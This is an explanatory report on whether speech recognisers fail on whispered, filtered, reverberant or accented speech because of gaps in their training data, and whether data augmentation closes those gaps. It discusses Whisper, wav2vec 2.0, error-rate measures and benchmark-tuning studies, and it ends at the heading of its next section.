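# Training-data gaps as a cause of speech recognition failures, and whether data augmentation closes them

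## How speech recognisers learn, and what counts as a gap in their training

A speech recogniser, or automatic speech recognition (ASR) model, turns recorded speech into text. Dictation software, automatic captions and voice assistants all contain one. The best recognisers make few mistakes on easy material. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) list an error rate of 1.4% of words for clean recordings of English audiobooks, based on systems from around 2023 and 2024. They list 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

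A speech recogniser that copes with ordinary speech can do much worse on whispering, speech with some frequencies filtered out, speech that a machine has taken apart and rebuilt (resynthesised speech), and recordings deliberately altered to mislead it. People can often still follow the words. One explanation is that the recogniser's training data lacked such sounds, which suggests adding them, or artificial sounds like them, to that data. Whether this explanation is right, and whether adding the sounds would help, depends on how the recogniser turns sound into text and on what training optimises.

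### From waveform to text

Take a 30-second recording of someone speaking. The computer stores it as a waveform, a long list of air-pressure measurements. Whisper, the recogniser that OpenAI's Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) presented in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, uses 16,000 measurements a second, so the recording comes to 480,000 numbers. (The name has nothing to do with whispered speech.)

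Whisper, like many recognisers, first converts this list into a spectrogram, a table of sound energy by time and frequency. Speech changes too quickly to analyse the whole recording at once, so the program cuts it into overlapping 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. A Fourier transform splits the sound in each window into its component frequencies. The program then groups these into 80 bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing does, and takes the logarithm of the energy in each. (Jurafsky and Martin give 128 bands for Whisper.) The 30 seconds of audio become 3,000 columns of 80 numbers. The conversion keeps the strength of each frequency but discards its phase, which is its position in its cycle, as the online *Speech Recognition Course* explains.

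Some kinds of processing are easy to see in the table. A filter that deletes everything between 1,000 and 2,000 hertz, for example, leaves a horizontal stripe of near silence across every column of the spectrogram. The term "unnatural spectrum" refers to patterns like this, which no voice, room or ordinary recording produces.

A neural network must then turn 3,000 columns into a line of text. The average word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or 25 columns, while the average English word has about five letters. The training data doesn't mark which columns belong to which letter. Recognisers deal with this missing alignment in two main ways.

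A CTC model labels each short slice of sound and then merges the labels into text. The initials stand for connectionist temporal classification, the method that Graves and colleagues (2006) introduced in a paper of that name. Each slice gets either a letter or a "blank". A fixed rule collapses runs of the same letter and afterwards deletes the blanks. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for blanks with the word "dinner". Without them, the labels d i i n n n e r r collapse to "diner". With a blank (here an underscore) between the two n's, the labels d i _ n n _ n e r r come out correctly. Many label sequences lead to the same word, so the probability of a transcript $Y$ given the sound $X$ is a sum over all of them:

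$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{A\,\to\, Y}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(a_t\mid X)$$

Here $A\to Y$ means that the label sequence $A$ collapses to $Y$, and $a_t$ is the label of slice $t$ out of $T$. The product treats each label as independent of its neighbours given the audio. A CTC model therefore learns little about which words tend to follow which, so developers usually add a separate language model.

An encoder-decoder model writes its transcript token by token, a token being a letter, a word or a piece of a word. The encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and the decoder conditions each token on those vectors and on the text so far:

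$$P(Y\mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X)$$

Whisper is of this type. Because every token depends on the earlier ones, the model learns a language model from its transcripts, a strength that Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) stress in their survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*. When the sound is poor, the decoder can fall back on what text usually looks like. This may recover a mumbled word in a familiar phrase, but it may also produce fluent text with no basis in the recording. During Whisper's development, Radford and colleagues found that the model inserted speakers' names that were plausible but almost always wrong. Many training transcripts had included such names, although the sound rarely gave any clue to them. The researchers removed the behaviour by briefly training the model further on transcripts without such names.

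### Measuring errors and added noise

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the output with the words actually spoken, using as few edits as possible, and counts substituted words ($S$), deleted words ($D$) and inserted words ($I$). With $N$ words actually spoken,

$$\text{WER}=100\times\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion in a 13-word stretch of a telephone call. That is 10 errors over 13 words, a WER of 76.9%. Insertions have no upper limit, so WER can exceed 100%. If someone says "stop" and the output is "the shop is", one substitution and two insertions over one spoken word give 300%. In practice, the improved large version of Whisper scored 156.5% on Sindhi sentences. A program that wrote nothing would score 100%, because every word would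 count as a deletion, so it makes little sense to rank models by scores this high.

WER also counts harmless differences in style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spelling and formatting before the comparison cut WER by up to half on several test sets. Two WER figures are comparable only if the testers standardised the text in the same way.

For noise, the standard measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the speech relative to the added sound, in decibels:

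$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{power of the speech}}{\text{power of the added sound}}$$

If the speech has an average power of 0.02 and the noise 0.002 in the same units, their ratio is 10, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 dB. If the noise falls to 0.0002, the SNR rises to 20 dB. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and a higher SNR means the noise is quieter relative to the speech. But SNR measures only the total power of the noise, not how it is spread across frequencies, so a hiss and a whistle at the same SNR can do very different damage. There is no obvious way to assign an SNR to speech with a deleted frequency band, because the filter adds no sound.

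### What training minimises

Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to make the correct transcripts more probable. For a recording $x$ with transcript $y$, the loss is $\ell_\theta(x,y)=-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct transcript a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. CTC and encoder-decoder models both use a loss of this form but compute the probability differently.

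The aim is a low average. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the training distribution, the range of sounds in the training data with the frequency of each. With $n$ recordings from it, training minimises

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)$$

Statisticians call the sum on the right the empirical risk. It evaluates the model at only $n$ points. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes the distribution that the sum represents as having "zero support" between the samples, meaning that it gives no weight to anything except the recordings.

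Data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of recordings while keeping their original transcripts, spreads that weight out. Let $g$ be an alteration, such as adding hiss or applying a filter, and let $G$ be the distribution from which the program draws it. The objective becomes

$$R_{\text{aug}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\big[\ell_\theta(g(x_i),\,y_i)\big]$$

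Augmentation changes the sounds but keeps the same loss function and transcripts, so each recording stands for a range of variants. In practice, the program approximates the average loss over these variants by drawing one or a few random alterations of each recording and training on the results. SpecAugment, a widely used scheme, blanks out random blocks of the spectrogram.

Replacing each training point with such a cloud is known generally as vicinal risk minimisation, "vicinal" meaning neighbouring. *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models* (Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues, 2021) applies this to speech. Each cloud is a mixture of bell curves, and a sample is drawn by picking one of several filtered versions of the recording at random and adding white noise to it. Minimising the loss over the whole cloud favours models whose answer stays the same as the sound varies within it, and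 how much variation that covers depends on what $G$ contains. Faint noise produces close neighbours, while a filter that removes a third of the spectrum produces something most people would hesitate to call a neighbour. Both are valid under the formula, which does not require an altered copy to be a sound that anyone could meet outside a laboratory.

Data augmentation requires the transcript to remain correct for the altered audio. If a filter removes whatever distinguished "bat" from "pat", the model is still trained to output "bat", and an encoder-decoder model can do so only by guessing from the surrounding text. More generally, *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) warns that badly chosen alterations can introduce biases that outweigh the benefit. Training then minimises a loss that poorly approximates the intended one.

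### Why a low average guarantees so little

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution is whispered speech and the rest is ordinary. The average splits into two parts:

$$R=(1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{ordinary}}+\varepsilon\,R_{\text{whispered}}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000, and the model's loss is 0.1 on ordinary speech and 4.6, a near-total failure, on whispers. Whispers then contribute 0.000046 to an average loss of about 0.1, which is less than 0.05% of it. Even perfecting the model on whispers would barely lower the average. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the second term vanishes and $R_{\text{whispered}}$ can take any value without affecting the objective.

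The same holds for test scores, which are also averages over some collection of sounds. In Radford and colleagues' comparison, a version of the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 that Meta's researchers had fine-tuned on audiobooks had an error rate of 2.7% on clean audiobook recordings and 65.8% on dinner-party speech. Part of that difference must arise because dinner-party speech is hard for anyone to follow, but the audiobook score did not indicate how badly the recogniser would do on it.

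A recogniser with a low average error may still fail on a rare kind of sound, such as whispering, but it won't necessarily. Whispered and ordinary speech share words, rhythm and much of the shape of the spectrum, so what a model learns from one may carry over to the other. Every recording it processes in use is new in some respect, and it handles most of them. Only a test on the rare kind of sound can show how well the recogniser handles it.

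### Absent and rare

A training gap is a kind of input that is absent from the training data or very rare in it. The difference between absent and rare matters much more in a large corpus than in a small one. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio. If one part in 100,000 of that audio were whispered (a share made up for this calculation), the corpus would still hold 6.8 hours of whispering, or about 800 segments of 30 seconds. Whisper was trained on 256 segments at a time, so a whispered segment would appear roughly once every 390 steps.

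Whether 6.8 hours is a lot depends on how they are used in training. Tabrej and colleagues report that wav2vec 2.0, after training on 53,000 hours of speech without transcripts, reached leading results on audiobooks with as little as ten minutes of transcribed speech. So a few hours can teach a recogniser a good deal. But those ten minutes were all of its final training data, whereas the 6.8 hours would be mixed into 680,000. The training objective would give them almost no weight, and the model may or may not learn what they contain. Saying that whispering was missing from the training data is therefore a stronger claim than saying it was scarce, and the two problems call for different remedies. Missing sounds have to be added, whereas for scarce ones it might be enough to sample the existing recordings more often.

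Whether training data has a gap also depends on how narrowly one defines the missing kind of input, so anyone who claims a gap has to specify that definition. Filtered speech is an example, because telephone networks routinely filter speech. Switchboard, a corpus of telephone calls from the early 1990s, has 240 hours of speech sampled 8,000 times a second, a rate that can't represent anything above 4,000 hertz. A recogniser with telephone calls in its training data has been trained on a lot of speech without high frequencies, but perhaps none with a band of middle frequencies removed.

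### Three kinds of unusual input

It helps to sort unusual inputs by how they came about.

- Natural but rare speech comes from a human voice in a real place, with nobody tampering. Whispering is an example. So is the speech of children, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as quite difficult for a system that has learned only from adults.

- Artificially processed speech has gone through a fixed procedure that would be the same whatever recogniser came afterwards. An example is a sentence that has passed through a band-stop filter, which deletes one range of frequencies and leaves the rest.

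- Adversarial audio is sound that somebody has altered on purpose to make a recogniser err, usually while people still hear the original words. An example is a news bulletin with a faint added noise that makes the model output a sentence of the attacker's choosing. The attacker picks the noise for its effect on the model, typically by computer search.

Whether audio is natural or artificial does not determine how rare it is in training data. Telephone speech is common even though it is artificially processed, and some natural dialects barely appear in any corpus. Frequency in the training data is an awkward measure for adversarial audio, because an attacker working against a finished model searches for sounds that fool that particular model. Those exact sounds are unlikely to be in its training data, so their absence alone does little to explain why the model fails.

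### Three claims that need different evidence

People who blame training data for a failure often assert three things at once:

1. The failing inputs were missing from training.
2. Their absence caused the failure.
3. Adding them, or sounds like them, cures it.

To show that a kind of input was missing from the training data, such as whispers or spectra with missing bands, someone has to search the recordings for it and report how many examples there are. Often only the developer can do this. OpenAI, for example, released Whisper's models but not its training code or data. Labels are an unreliable substitute for listening to the recordings. Whisper's corpus appeared to contain 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish, but Radford and colleagues found that most of it was English audio that a language detector had misclassified. Poor recognition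 of a sound is not evidence that the sound was missing, because whether missing training data causes such failures is the question being tested.

Showing that a gap in the training data caused a failure requires a comparison in which little else varies. The best test is to train the same design twice on the same number of hours, once with whispers and once without, and test both on whispers from new speakers. Comparing two finished products is weaker evidence, since they will also differ in size, design and much else. The tester also has to check that the words can still be made out, and the natural way is to see whether human listeners understand them. But as Radford and colleagues observe, people usually take such tests with little or no training on the particular kind of material. If listeners who have never heard speech with a deleted frequency band still understand it, lack of exposure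 can't be the whole explanation for the recogniser's failure. Something about how the recogniser learns or uses sound must also make it need exposure that people don't.

Testing the claim that added data fixes a failure requires retraining the model and testing it on audio that was not used in the retraining. If the added audio is the kind that was missing, an improvement also supports the claim that the gap caused the failure. With artificial substitutes, one claim can be true and the other false. A recogniser might fail on filtered speech because its design relies on a narrow band of frequencies, and training with random bands deleted might force it to use the others. The added data would then fix the failure even though missing data was not the underlying cause. Conversely, a lack of real whispers might cause a failure that synthetic whispers are too crude to fix.

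"Sounds like them" needs care because it could cover anything from the same filter at a slightly different setting to a different distortion. Oglic and colleagues say that training on speech with added noise helps considerably when the test conditions roughly match the training conditions, but that error rates rise severely in new conditions. A test that uses the same noise from the same library therefore shows only that the model has learned that noise. The test should also include ordinary speech. *Data Augmentation Revisited* (2019) argues that the benefit of augmentation depends on the model's loss on the original data, regardless of its loss on the altered copies.

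### Three views of the failures

This report compares three competing explanations for these failures. The first is that recognisers fail on unusual sounds because those sounds were absent or scarce in training, and that adding them fixes most of the failures. The second is that recognisers use different parts of the sound from people, so a change that leaves speech intelligible to a listener can remove or corrupt the parts the model relies on. The third is that adversarial audio is a separate problem, because it comes from a deliberate search for a model's errors, and broader training data won't necessarily stop that search from succeeding.

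These accounts can be combined. A recogniser may depend on the wrong part of the sound because training on its data never penalised it for doing so. If so, the first two accounts describe the same failure at different levels of explanation. Missing data could also explain most errors on whispered speech but hardly any of the errors an attacker causes.

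## The case that failures come from missing training data

The simplest of the three explanations is that recognisers fail on kinds of speech missing from their training data. If so, training them on more varied recordings should remove most failures. The best-known evidence comes from researchers at Facebook (2020) and OpenAI (2022), who trained recognisers on a much wider range of speech than was usual then.

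### What broad training data achieved

In 2022, Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that came with transcripts. Of these, 117,000 hours were in languages other than English and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations, leaving about 438,000 hours of English transcription. LibriSpeech, the audiobook corpus central to speech recognition research at the time, has 960 hours. The team filtered out poor transcripts, including those generated by other speech recognisers, but wanted the audio to be as varied as possible. They trained their first models without data augmentation, relying on "the diversity contained within such a large dataset".

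They then compared an improved large Whisper model, which did use SpecAugment, with the audiobook-trained version of wav2vec 2.0 that had scored 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings and 65.8% on dinner parties. Whisper scored the same 2.7% on LibriSpeech but 25.5% on dinner parties. It also did much better on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud (9.0% against 29.9%), and on interviews with African American speakers (16.2% against 35.6%). On average, it made 55.2% fewer errors outside clean LibriSpeech, although it had not been trained on any of these collections' training data.

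The strongest support for the missing-data view comes from comparing recognisers with people. Recognisers trained on LibriSpeech could match or beat a human transcriber on LibriSpeech, but they made roughly twice as many errors as that person on other collections. Radford and colleagues suspected that this was because the models had been trained on one of the collections, while the person had not trained on any. A model trained this way may do well by "exploiting those dataset-specific quirks that humans are oblivious to". The best Whisper models, which were not trained on any of the collections either, roughly matched the person's accuracy across them. Only one person took part, but if varied data is enough for a recogniser to match a listener, there is less need to suppose that the two use different parts of the sound. However, the collections contained only natural speech, so the result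 doesn't cover filtered or resynthesised speech.

Whisper's results across languages point the same way. The more hours of a language its corpus contained, the lower the error rate, and the fitted trend had WER halving for every 16-fold increase in data. With $h$ hours of training audio, that means

$$\text{WER}\propto h^{-1/4}$$

so going from 40% to 10% would take 256 times as much audio. On logarithmic scales the trend accounted for 83% of the variation between languages. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than the trend predicted. Radford and colleagues suggest that these languages might be too unlike the mostly Indo-European training data, that the model's way of splitting text into tokens might suit them badly, or that their data might be poorer. Only the first and last of these are faults in the data.

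Researchers can also deliberately collect more data for a language that has little. Diaconu, Vînaga and Alexe (2026), in *RO-N3WS*, collected 105 hours of Romanian television news and corrected the transcripts by hand. Fine-tuning existing recognisers on even a limited amount of this data substantially lowered their error rates, both on news and on films, audiobooks, children's stories and podcasts. Real recordings worked consistently better than synthetic speech.

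### Holding the design fixed

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 differ in design as well as data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data. An earlier Facebook paper, *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2020), comes closer. It trained the same 270-million-parameter CTC model on each of five public datasets separately and then on all five together. It tested every version on public social media videos, a kind of material that none of the datasets contained. The error rates below are for the middle of three difficulty levels, without a separate language model.

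| Training data | Hours | WER on videos |
|---|---|---|
| Read newspaper text | 81.5 | 73.1% |
| Common Voice | 693 | 70.5% |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 960 | 37.6% |
| Telephone conversations | 2,300 | 33.8% |
| TED talks | 452 | 32.0% |
| All five | 4,500 | 22.4% |
| All five, then added noise and reverberation | 4,500 | 21.5% |
| Social media videos | 5,000 | 19.1% |

The combined model beat every single-dataset model by about ten points or more. It also did no worse than each of those models on the kind of speech that model was trained on. On TED talks, for example, its error rate was 5.7%, against 7.9% for the model trained only on TED talks. Some of the advantage must come from the larger total hours of training data, since the researchers didn't train a combined model on a smaller, matched amount.

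Fine-tuning on one hour of the videos closed almost all of the remaining gap between 22.4% and 19.1%. It brought the combined model to 19.2%, practically the same as the model trained on 5,000 hours of the videos. Fine-tuning on only ten minutes brought it to 21.6%. This is about the strongest support the missing-data view could get, because the researchers could identify the missing material and make up the deficit with a small amount of it.

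Augmentation helped too, though less. After the researchers fine-tuned the combined model on copies of its training data with added noise and reverberation, its error rate on dinner-party recordings fell from 56.9% to 51.7%. Its average error rate on the ordinary public test sets rose from 6.6% to 6.8%.

### Whispered speech

Whispering is a good test of the view because the missing sound is easy to specify. The vocal folds don't vibrate, so a whisper has no pitch and sounds like shaped noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, a paper from Alibaba, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several recognisers on a corpus of normal and whispered Mandarin. They used the character error rate (CER), the WER formula applied to written characters instead of words.

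| Recogniser | Normal speech | Whispered speech |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-v3 | 3.95% | 18.93% |
| Whisper-v3, fine-tuned | 1.62% | 6.69% |
| Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | 1.05% | 3.98% |
| Fun-ASR | 0.72% | 19.50% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.64% | 3.79% |
| Seed-ASR | 0.65% | 1.58% |
| Xu and colleagues' model | 0.63% | 1.31% |

Before fine-tuning, whispering cost Whisper-v3 almost 15 percentage points. Afterwards it cost about five. Counted this way, fine-tuning closed two thirds of the gap.

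But the error rate on normal speech also fell, by 59%, and there is no obvious gap in the training data to explain that. The error rate on whispered speech fell only slightly more, by 65%, so the model still made 4.1 times as many errors on whispers as on normal speech, compared with 4.8 times before. It may have learned about whispers, or mostly about this corpus, including its microphones, types of sentence and transcription conventions. If every error rate in the corpus had fallen by 59%, the whispered error rate would have been 7.8%, not far from the 6.69% that Xu and colleagues report. However, the whispered error rate had much further to fall in absolute terms, and it isn't clear that the two should be compared proportionally. A better comparison would fine-tune a second copy of Whisper-v3 on the normal recordings alone and test it on the whispers. Xu and colleagues do not report such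 a control or specify what data they used to fine-tune Whisper-v3.

Some of the remaining errors might be unavoidable. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, and whispering removes it, so even a perfect recogniser would have to infer some words from context. But the missing pitch can't account for most of the 6.69% error rate, because two other systems had error rates below 2% on the same recordings. Too little whispered data in fine-tuning could explain the difference, but so could the design of the model. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2-Audio, which had a 3.98% error rate with plain fine-tuning. The rate fell to 1.31% when they added a small network that estimates how unreliable each moment of the sound is and passes the estimate to the part of the model that writes the text. That network was also pretrained on thousands of hours of mixed audio, so the improvement didn't come purely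 from the design.

Fun-ASR, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR perform almost identically on normal speech, but their error rates on whispers range from 1.58% to 19.50%. The gap may exist because Seed-ASR was trained on whispers and Fun-ASR wasn't, but this is a guess, since outsiders can't search the training recordings.

The English results give the missing-data view less support. Fine-tuning lowered Whisper-v3's WER only from 8.20% to 7.95% on American whispers, and from 19.03% to 15.79% on Singaporean ones. Its WER on normal American speech rose slightly. The American gain may have been small partly because American whispers were only about three points harder than normal speech before fine-tuning, which left less room to improve. But the gap for Singaporean speakers was more than ten points, and fine-tuning narrowed it by only about two.

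The Singaporean figures also suggest a complication. Whisper-v3's error rate was 3.4 points higher for Singaporean speakers than for American ones with normal speech, and 10.8 points higher with whispers. If training on whispers and training on accents each fixed a separate part of the problem, the effects of whispering and accent should add up, but they don't. Someone who holds the missing-data view can reply that whispered Singaporean English must be much rarer than either whispered speech or Singaporean English. That's plausible, but it implies that filling gaps one at a time will leave many combinations uncovered.

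### Accents

Work on accents shows how easily researchers assume a gap in training data without checking for it. In *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, Fang, Xie and Liu (2026) describe background noise, heavy accents and regional dialects as "under-represented in training data". One of their tests uses L2-Arctic, a corpus of English read by people with six first languages. They state that Whisper had not encountered such accents in training but offer no evidence. Their claim seems unlikely, because a few hundred thousand hours of English from the internet would almost certainly include many speakers with common first languages other than English. These accents may well be scarce in the training data, but researchers would need to search the data to show that they are absent.

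Unfamiliar accents don't always cause many errors either, at least in clear read speech. In a test reported in *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), 13 of the 15 speakers were not native speakers of English. They read prepared sentences in a room without echoes, and a single annotator discarded recordings with mispronunciations or other faults. Fifteen leading publicly released recognisers had an average error rate of 4.4% on the remaining recordings. Conversation would be harder, and 15 speakers can't represent the world's accents.

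### Reverberation and distance

A distant microphone in a room picks up both the speaker's voice and its reverberation, the reflections from walls and furniture. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, Goswami (2026) measured the effect of reverberation on five sizes of Whisper. He combined each of 1,600 clean LibriSpeech recordings with a room impulse response, a record of how a room reflects a single click. The result sounds as if the speaker were in that room. Reverberation raised every model's error rate, by between 2.31 percentage points for the largest and 15.50 for the smallest.

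The direction of these results is credible, but the size of the effects may not be. Goswami reports a WER of 29.0% for the largest model on the clean recordings, while Xu and colleagues report 1.86% for Whisper-v3 on clean LibriSpeech. Goswami's CER was only 3.07%, which is hard to reconcile with nearly a third of the words being wrong. His program probably counted formatting differences as errors. The penalty in CER is also bigger for the largest model than for the next two smaller ones, so the ranking of model sizes depends on the measure. Goswami's paper also describes the room responses as measured in some places and simulated in others.

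Whisper's four smaller models learned from the same corpus, yet their penalties ranged from 5.94 to 15.50 points. Any shortage of reverberant speech in that corpus was the same for all four, so something else must explain the differences.

The FFASR results are more reliable and more recent, from September 2026. Saini and colleagues recorded new speech for the test and never release the test audio, so developers can't have trained on it. They placed the recordings in 14 simulated furnished rooms with up to two sources of noise each. Most of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, which makes room-simulation software, so they have an interest in simulation performing well. But they did check the simulation against a real office, and error rates on the measured and simulated versions differed by 1.7 points on average.

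The same 15 recognisers had an average error rate of 4.4% close to the speaker, 10.1% in rooms with an SNR of at least 14 dB, 20.5% between 8 and 12 dB, and 41.3% at 6 dB or below. Their error rates were within two points of each other close to the speaker but ranged from 28.4% to 57.0% at the lowest SNR. A moving speaker added another one to three points. Two of the smallest Whisper models, which are not among these 15, had error rates of 117% and 137% in the worst condition because they kept producing repeated or invented sentences when the audio was almost all noise.

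Saini and colleagues point out that developers routinely train large recognisers on simulated reverberation. If a recogniser was trained that way, its errors on far-field speech can't be explained simply by an absence of reverberant speech from its training data. At a low SNR, noise may mask quiet consonants so thoroughly that no amount of training would let a recogniser recover them. Saini and colleagues think this is part of the explanation, although they infer it from the pattern of errors. Without scores for human listeners on the same recordings, nobody can say how much of the 41.3% was avoidable.

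Defenders of the missing-data view can reasonably answer that the simulated reverberation in training was too crude. *Treble10* (2025), a paper about a far-field dataset, claims that far-field recognisers need training data that accurately represents how sound behaves in rooms. Saini and colleagues cite two studies in which more accurate simulated rooms reduced the median WER on real recordings by up to 38% compared with a simpler simulator. Those studies trained models that clean up audio before a recogniser transcribes it, so the evidence is indirect, but it does show that the quality of simulated data matters.

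Missing training data is hard to test as an explanation because it can be offered for any failure. If a recogniser trained on reverberant speech still fails on it, one can say that the training data had the wrong kind of reverberation. To test the explanation, one has to specify in advance what the better data would contain and how much it should help.

### Low scores on standard tests

These failures look especially bad next to the scores that developers advertise. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs* reports a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which ElevenLabs's recogniser led with a WER of 2.3%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9%, Mistral's Voxtral Small at 3% and OpenAI's GPT Transcribe at 3.31%. If these figures reflect how well the systems handle ordinary speech, moving the microphone across the room multiplies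 errors many times over. The apparent drop in accuracy is exaggerated, though, if the scores partly result from tuning to the tests.

There were grounds for suspicion long before 2026. When Likhomanenko and colleagues asked which public test sets predicted performance on their social media videos, scores on clean LibriSpeech turned out to be among the poorest predictors and scores on TED talks the best. (They had only six models to go on.)

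*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, published in August 2026 by Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume, tested 11 open models on cases where the audio doesn't determine the official transcript. A model that matches the transcript in these cases must be using information other than the audio.

Their first method used mistakes in the official transcripts of VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament. They flagged a passage when four accurate recognisers from the 11 all disagreed with the transcript. To score one of these four, they used the passages that the other three had flagged. People had also checked a subset of the passages, and 93% of the flagged corrections there matched theirs. The mistakes affected about 3% of the words in the test. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird give a shorter account of the work in *Measuring benchmark optimization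 in speech recognition*. Bezzam works for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and runs a leaderboard for recognisers. The paper reports that models that showed signs of tuning reproduced the mistakes 18 to 30% of the time, and that those with the best VoxPopuli scores did so most often.

In one recording the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the official transcript leaves out the thanks. Six of the 11 models left it out too. The researchers then had a speech synthesiser say the same sentence in different voices. Five models still dropped the thanks when the voice was a copy of the original speaker's. Only one did when it was the voice of someone who had spoken in the Parliament after the models' training ended, and none did when it was a generic voice. So the models could recognise the words, but something about the sound of the benchmark made them leave the words out.

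The other two methods gave similar results. When the researchers silenced numbers in LibriSpeech recordings, some of the strongest models still wrote the correct number in roughly 30 to 40% of cases, and several did so less often on new audiobook recordings. Some models also matched the transcripts' spelling with about 90% accuracy, writing "Mr" for parliamentary speech and "Mister" for audiobooks. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (July 2026) had already reported the same three kinds of behaviour.

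If about 3% of the words in the official transcripts are wrong and a model reproduces 18 to 30% of those mistakes, its WER will be roughly 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points lower than that of a model that reproduces none. That would be enough to change the ranking among systems that score 2 or 3%, but it is far too little to explain a rise from 4.4% to 41.3%. Familiarity with the test recordings can't have lowered the 4.4% figure either, because Saini and colleagues recorded that speech specially. Recognisers really are good at clear speech close to a microphone and much worse at speech from across a noisy room.

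The study also can't show whether the leaders in the Artificial Analysis ranking owe their positions to tuning, because none of those four systems was among the 11. Private test sets would help. Hugging Face announced in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* that it had added some, but the leaderboard's default average still uses only public ones.

Lebryk and colleagues see their findings as evidence of a second measurement problem, besides the familiar one that tests cover too few conditions. The findings also complicate the missing-data view, because models evidently learn a dataset's transcription conventions as well as how its speech sounds. They learn which words the transcribers leave out and how they spell, and can apply these conventions selectively when a recording sounds like the dataset. The same effect could influence any experiment that fine-tunes a recogniser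 on one part of a corpus and tests it on another.

### From a repair to a cause

Most of the evidence for the missing-data view comes from studies in which a recogniser failed on some kind of speech, researchers trained it on that kind of speech, and it improved. This shows that adding data can fix the failure, but not that missing data was its only cause.

The whispered speech results illustrate why a successful repair doesn't necessarily reveal the cause of a failure. Fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio on data that included whispers helped it reach 3.98%. Adding a network that estimates unreliability, along with the associated training, lowered that to 1.31%. If every successful repair revealed a cause, then the recogniser failed on whispers because it lacked this network, and "cause" would mean little more than "something that would have helped".

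A quick repair is also hard to interpret. Likhomanenko and colleagues needed only an hour of social media video to make up for the 5,000 hours missing from their combined model's training data. An hour is very little for learning to recognise speech in new conditions, and the model had evidently learned nearly everything it needed from 4,500 hours of other speech. The result therefore does not prove that the missing video was the whole problem. The hour may have taught the model new sounds, or just the videos' vocabulary and transcript style. An experiment could separate these possibilities by fine-tuning one copy of the model on the videos' original audio and another on clean re-recordings of the same words. If the second copy improved as much as the first, missing sounds would not be the explanation.

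Training data is still clearly a cause of such failures, and probably a large one for natural speech. The experiment with five datasets kept the model's design the same but changed its training data, and errors on unfamiliar videos varied enormously. The case is weaker for the claim that a particular failure, such as the one on whispers, comes from a particular gap in the data.

### Why hours are a poor measure

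One objection to the missing-data view comes from Whisper. Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized model on random samples of their corpus. Increasing the training data from about 3,400 to 13,600 hours cut the average word error rate on English from 30.5% to 14.4%, but increasing it from 54,000 hours to the full 681,000 cut the rate only from 10.9% to 9.9%. If missing data were the main problem, one might expect over 600,000 additional hours to help more.

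The usual reply, that hours of audio are a poor measure of diversity, is strong here. The experiment varied the quantity of audio using random samples, which have roughly the same mix of sounds as the whole, so the larger corpora contained more of everything but few new kinds of speech. Radford and colleagues' own explanations were that the model might need to be larger or train for longer, or that English recognition was approaching human accuracy, where little improvement remains. The average over 12 test sets could also hide progress on rare sounds such as whispers.

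The five-dataset experiment supports the reply more directly, because the kind of speech mattered more than the amount. On social media videos, the model trained on 452 hours of TED talks did better than the one trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, and slightly better than the one trained on 2,300 hours of telephone calls.

But calling a dataset diverse can be as uninformative as giving its hours, unless the kind of diversity is specified. Common Voice is very diverse in speakers and equipment, because many people recorded themselves with whatever they had. A model trained on its 693 hours still got 70.5% of the words wrong on the videos, hardly better than one trained on 81.5 hours of newspaper reading. Clip length may be the reason. Common Voice clips average 5.7 seconds and vary little, while the test videos average 11.6 seconds. The same model also got 68.5% of the words wrong on a set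 of TED recordings that averaged 11.3 seconds, but only 47.0% on another set that averaged 8.1 seconds, whereas the model trained on audiobooks did about equally well on both. Likhomanenko and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the important gap in Common Voice was a lack of longer clips, which adding more speakers, rooms or microphones would not have filled.

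## The case that recognisers rely on parts of speech that people do not need

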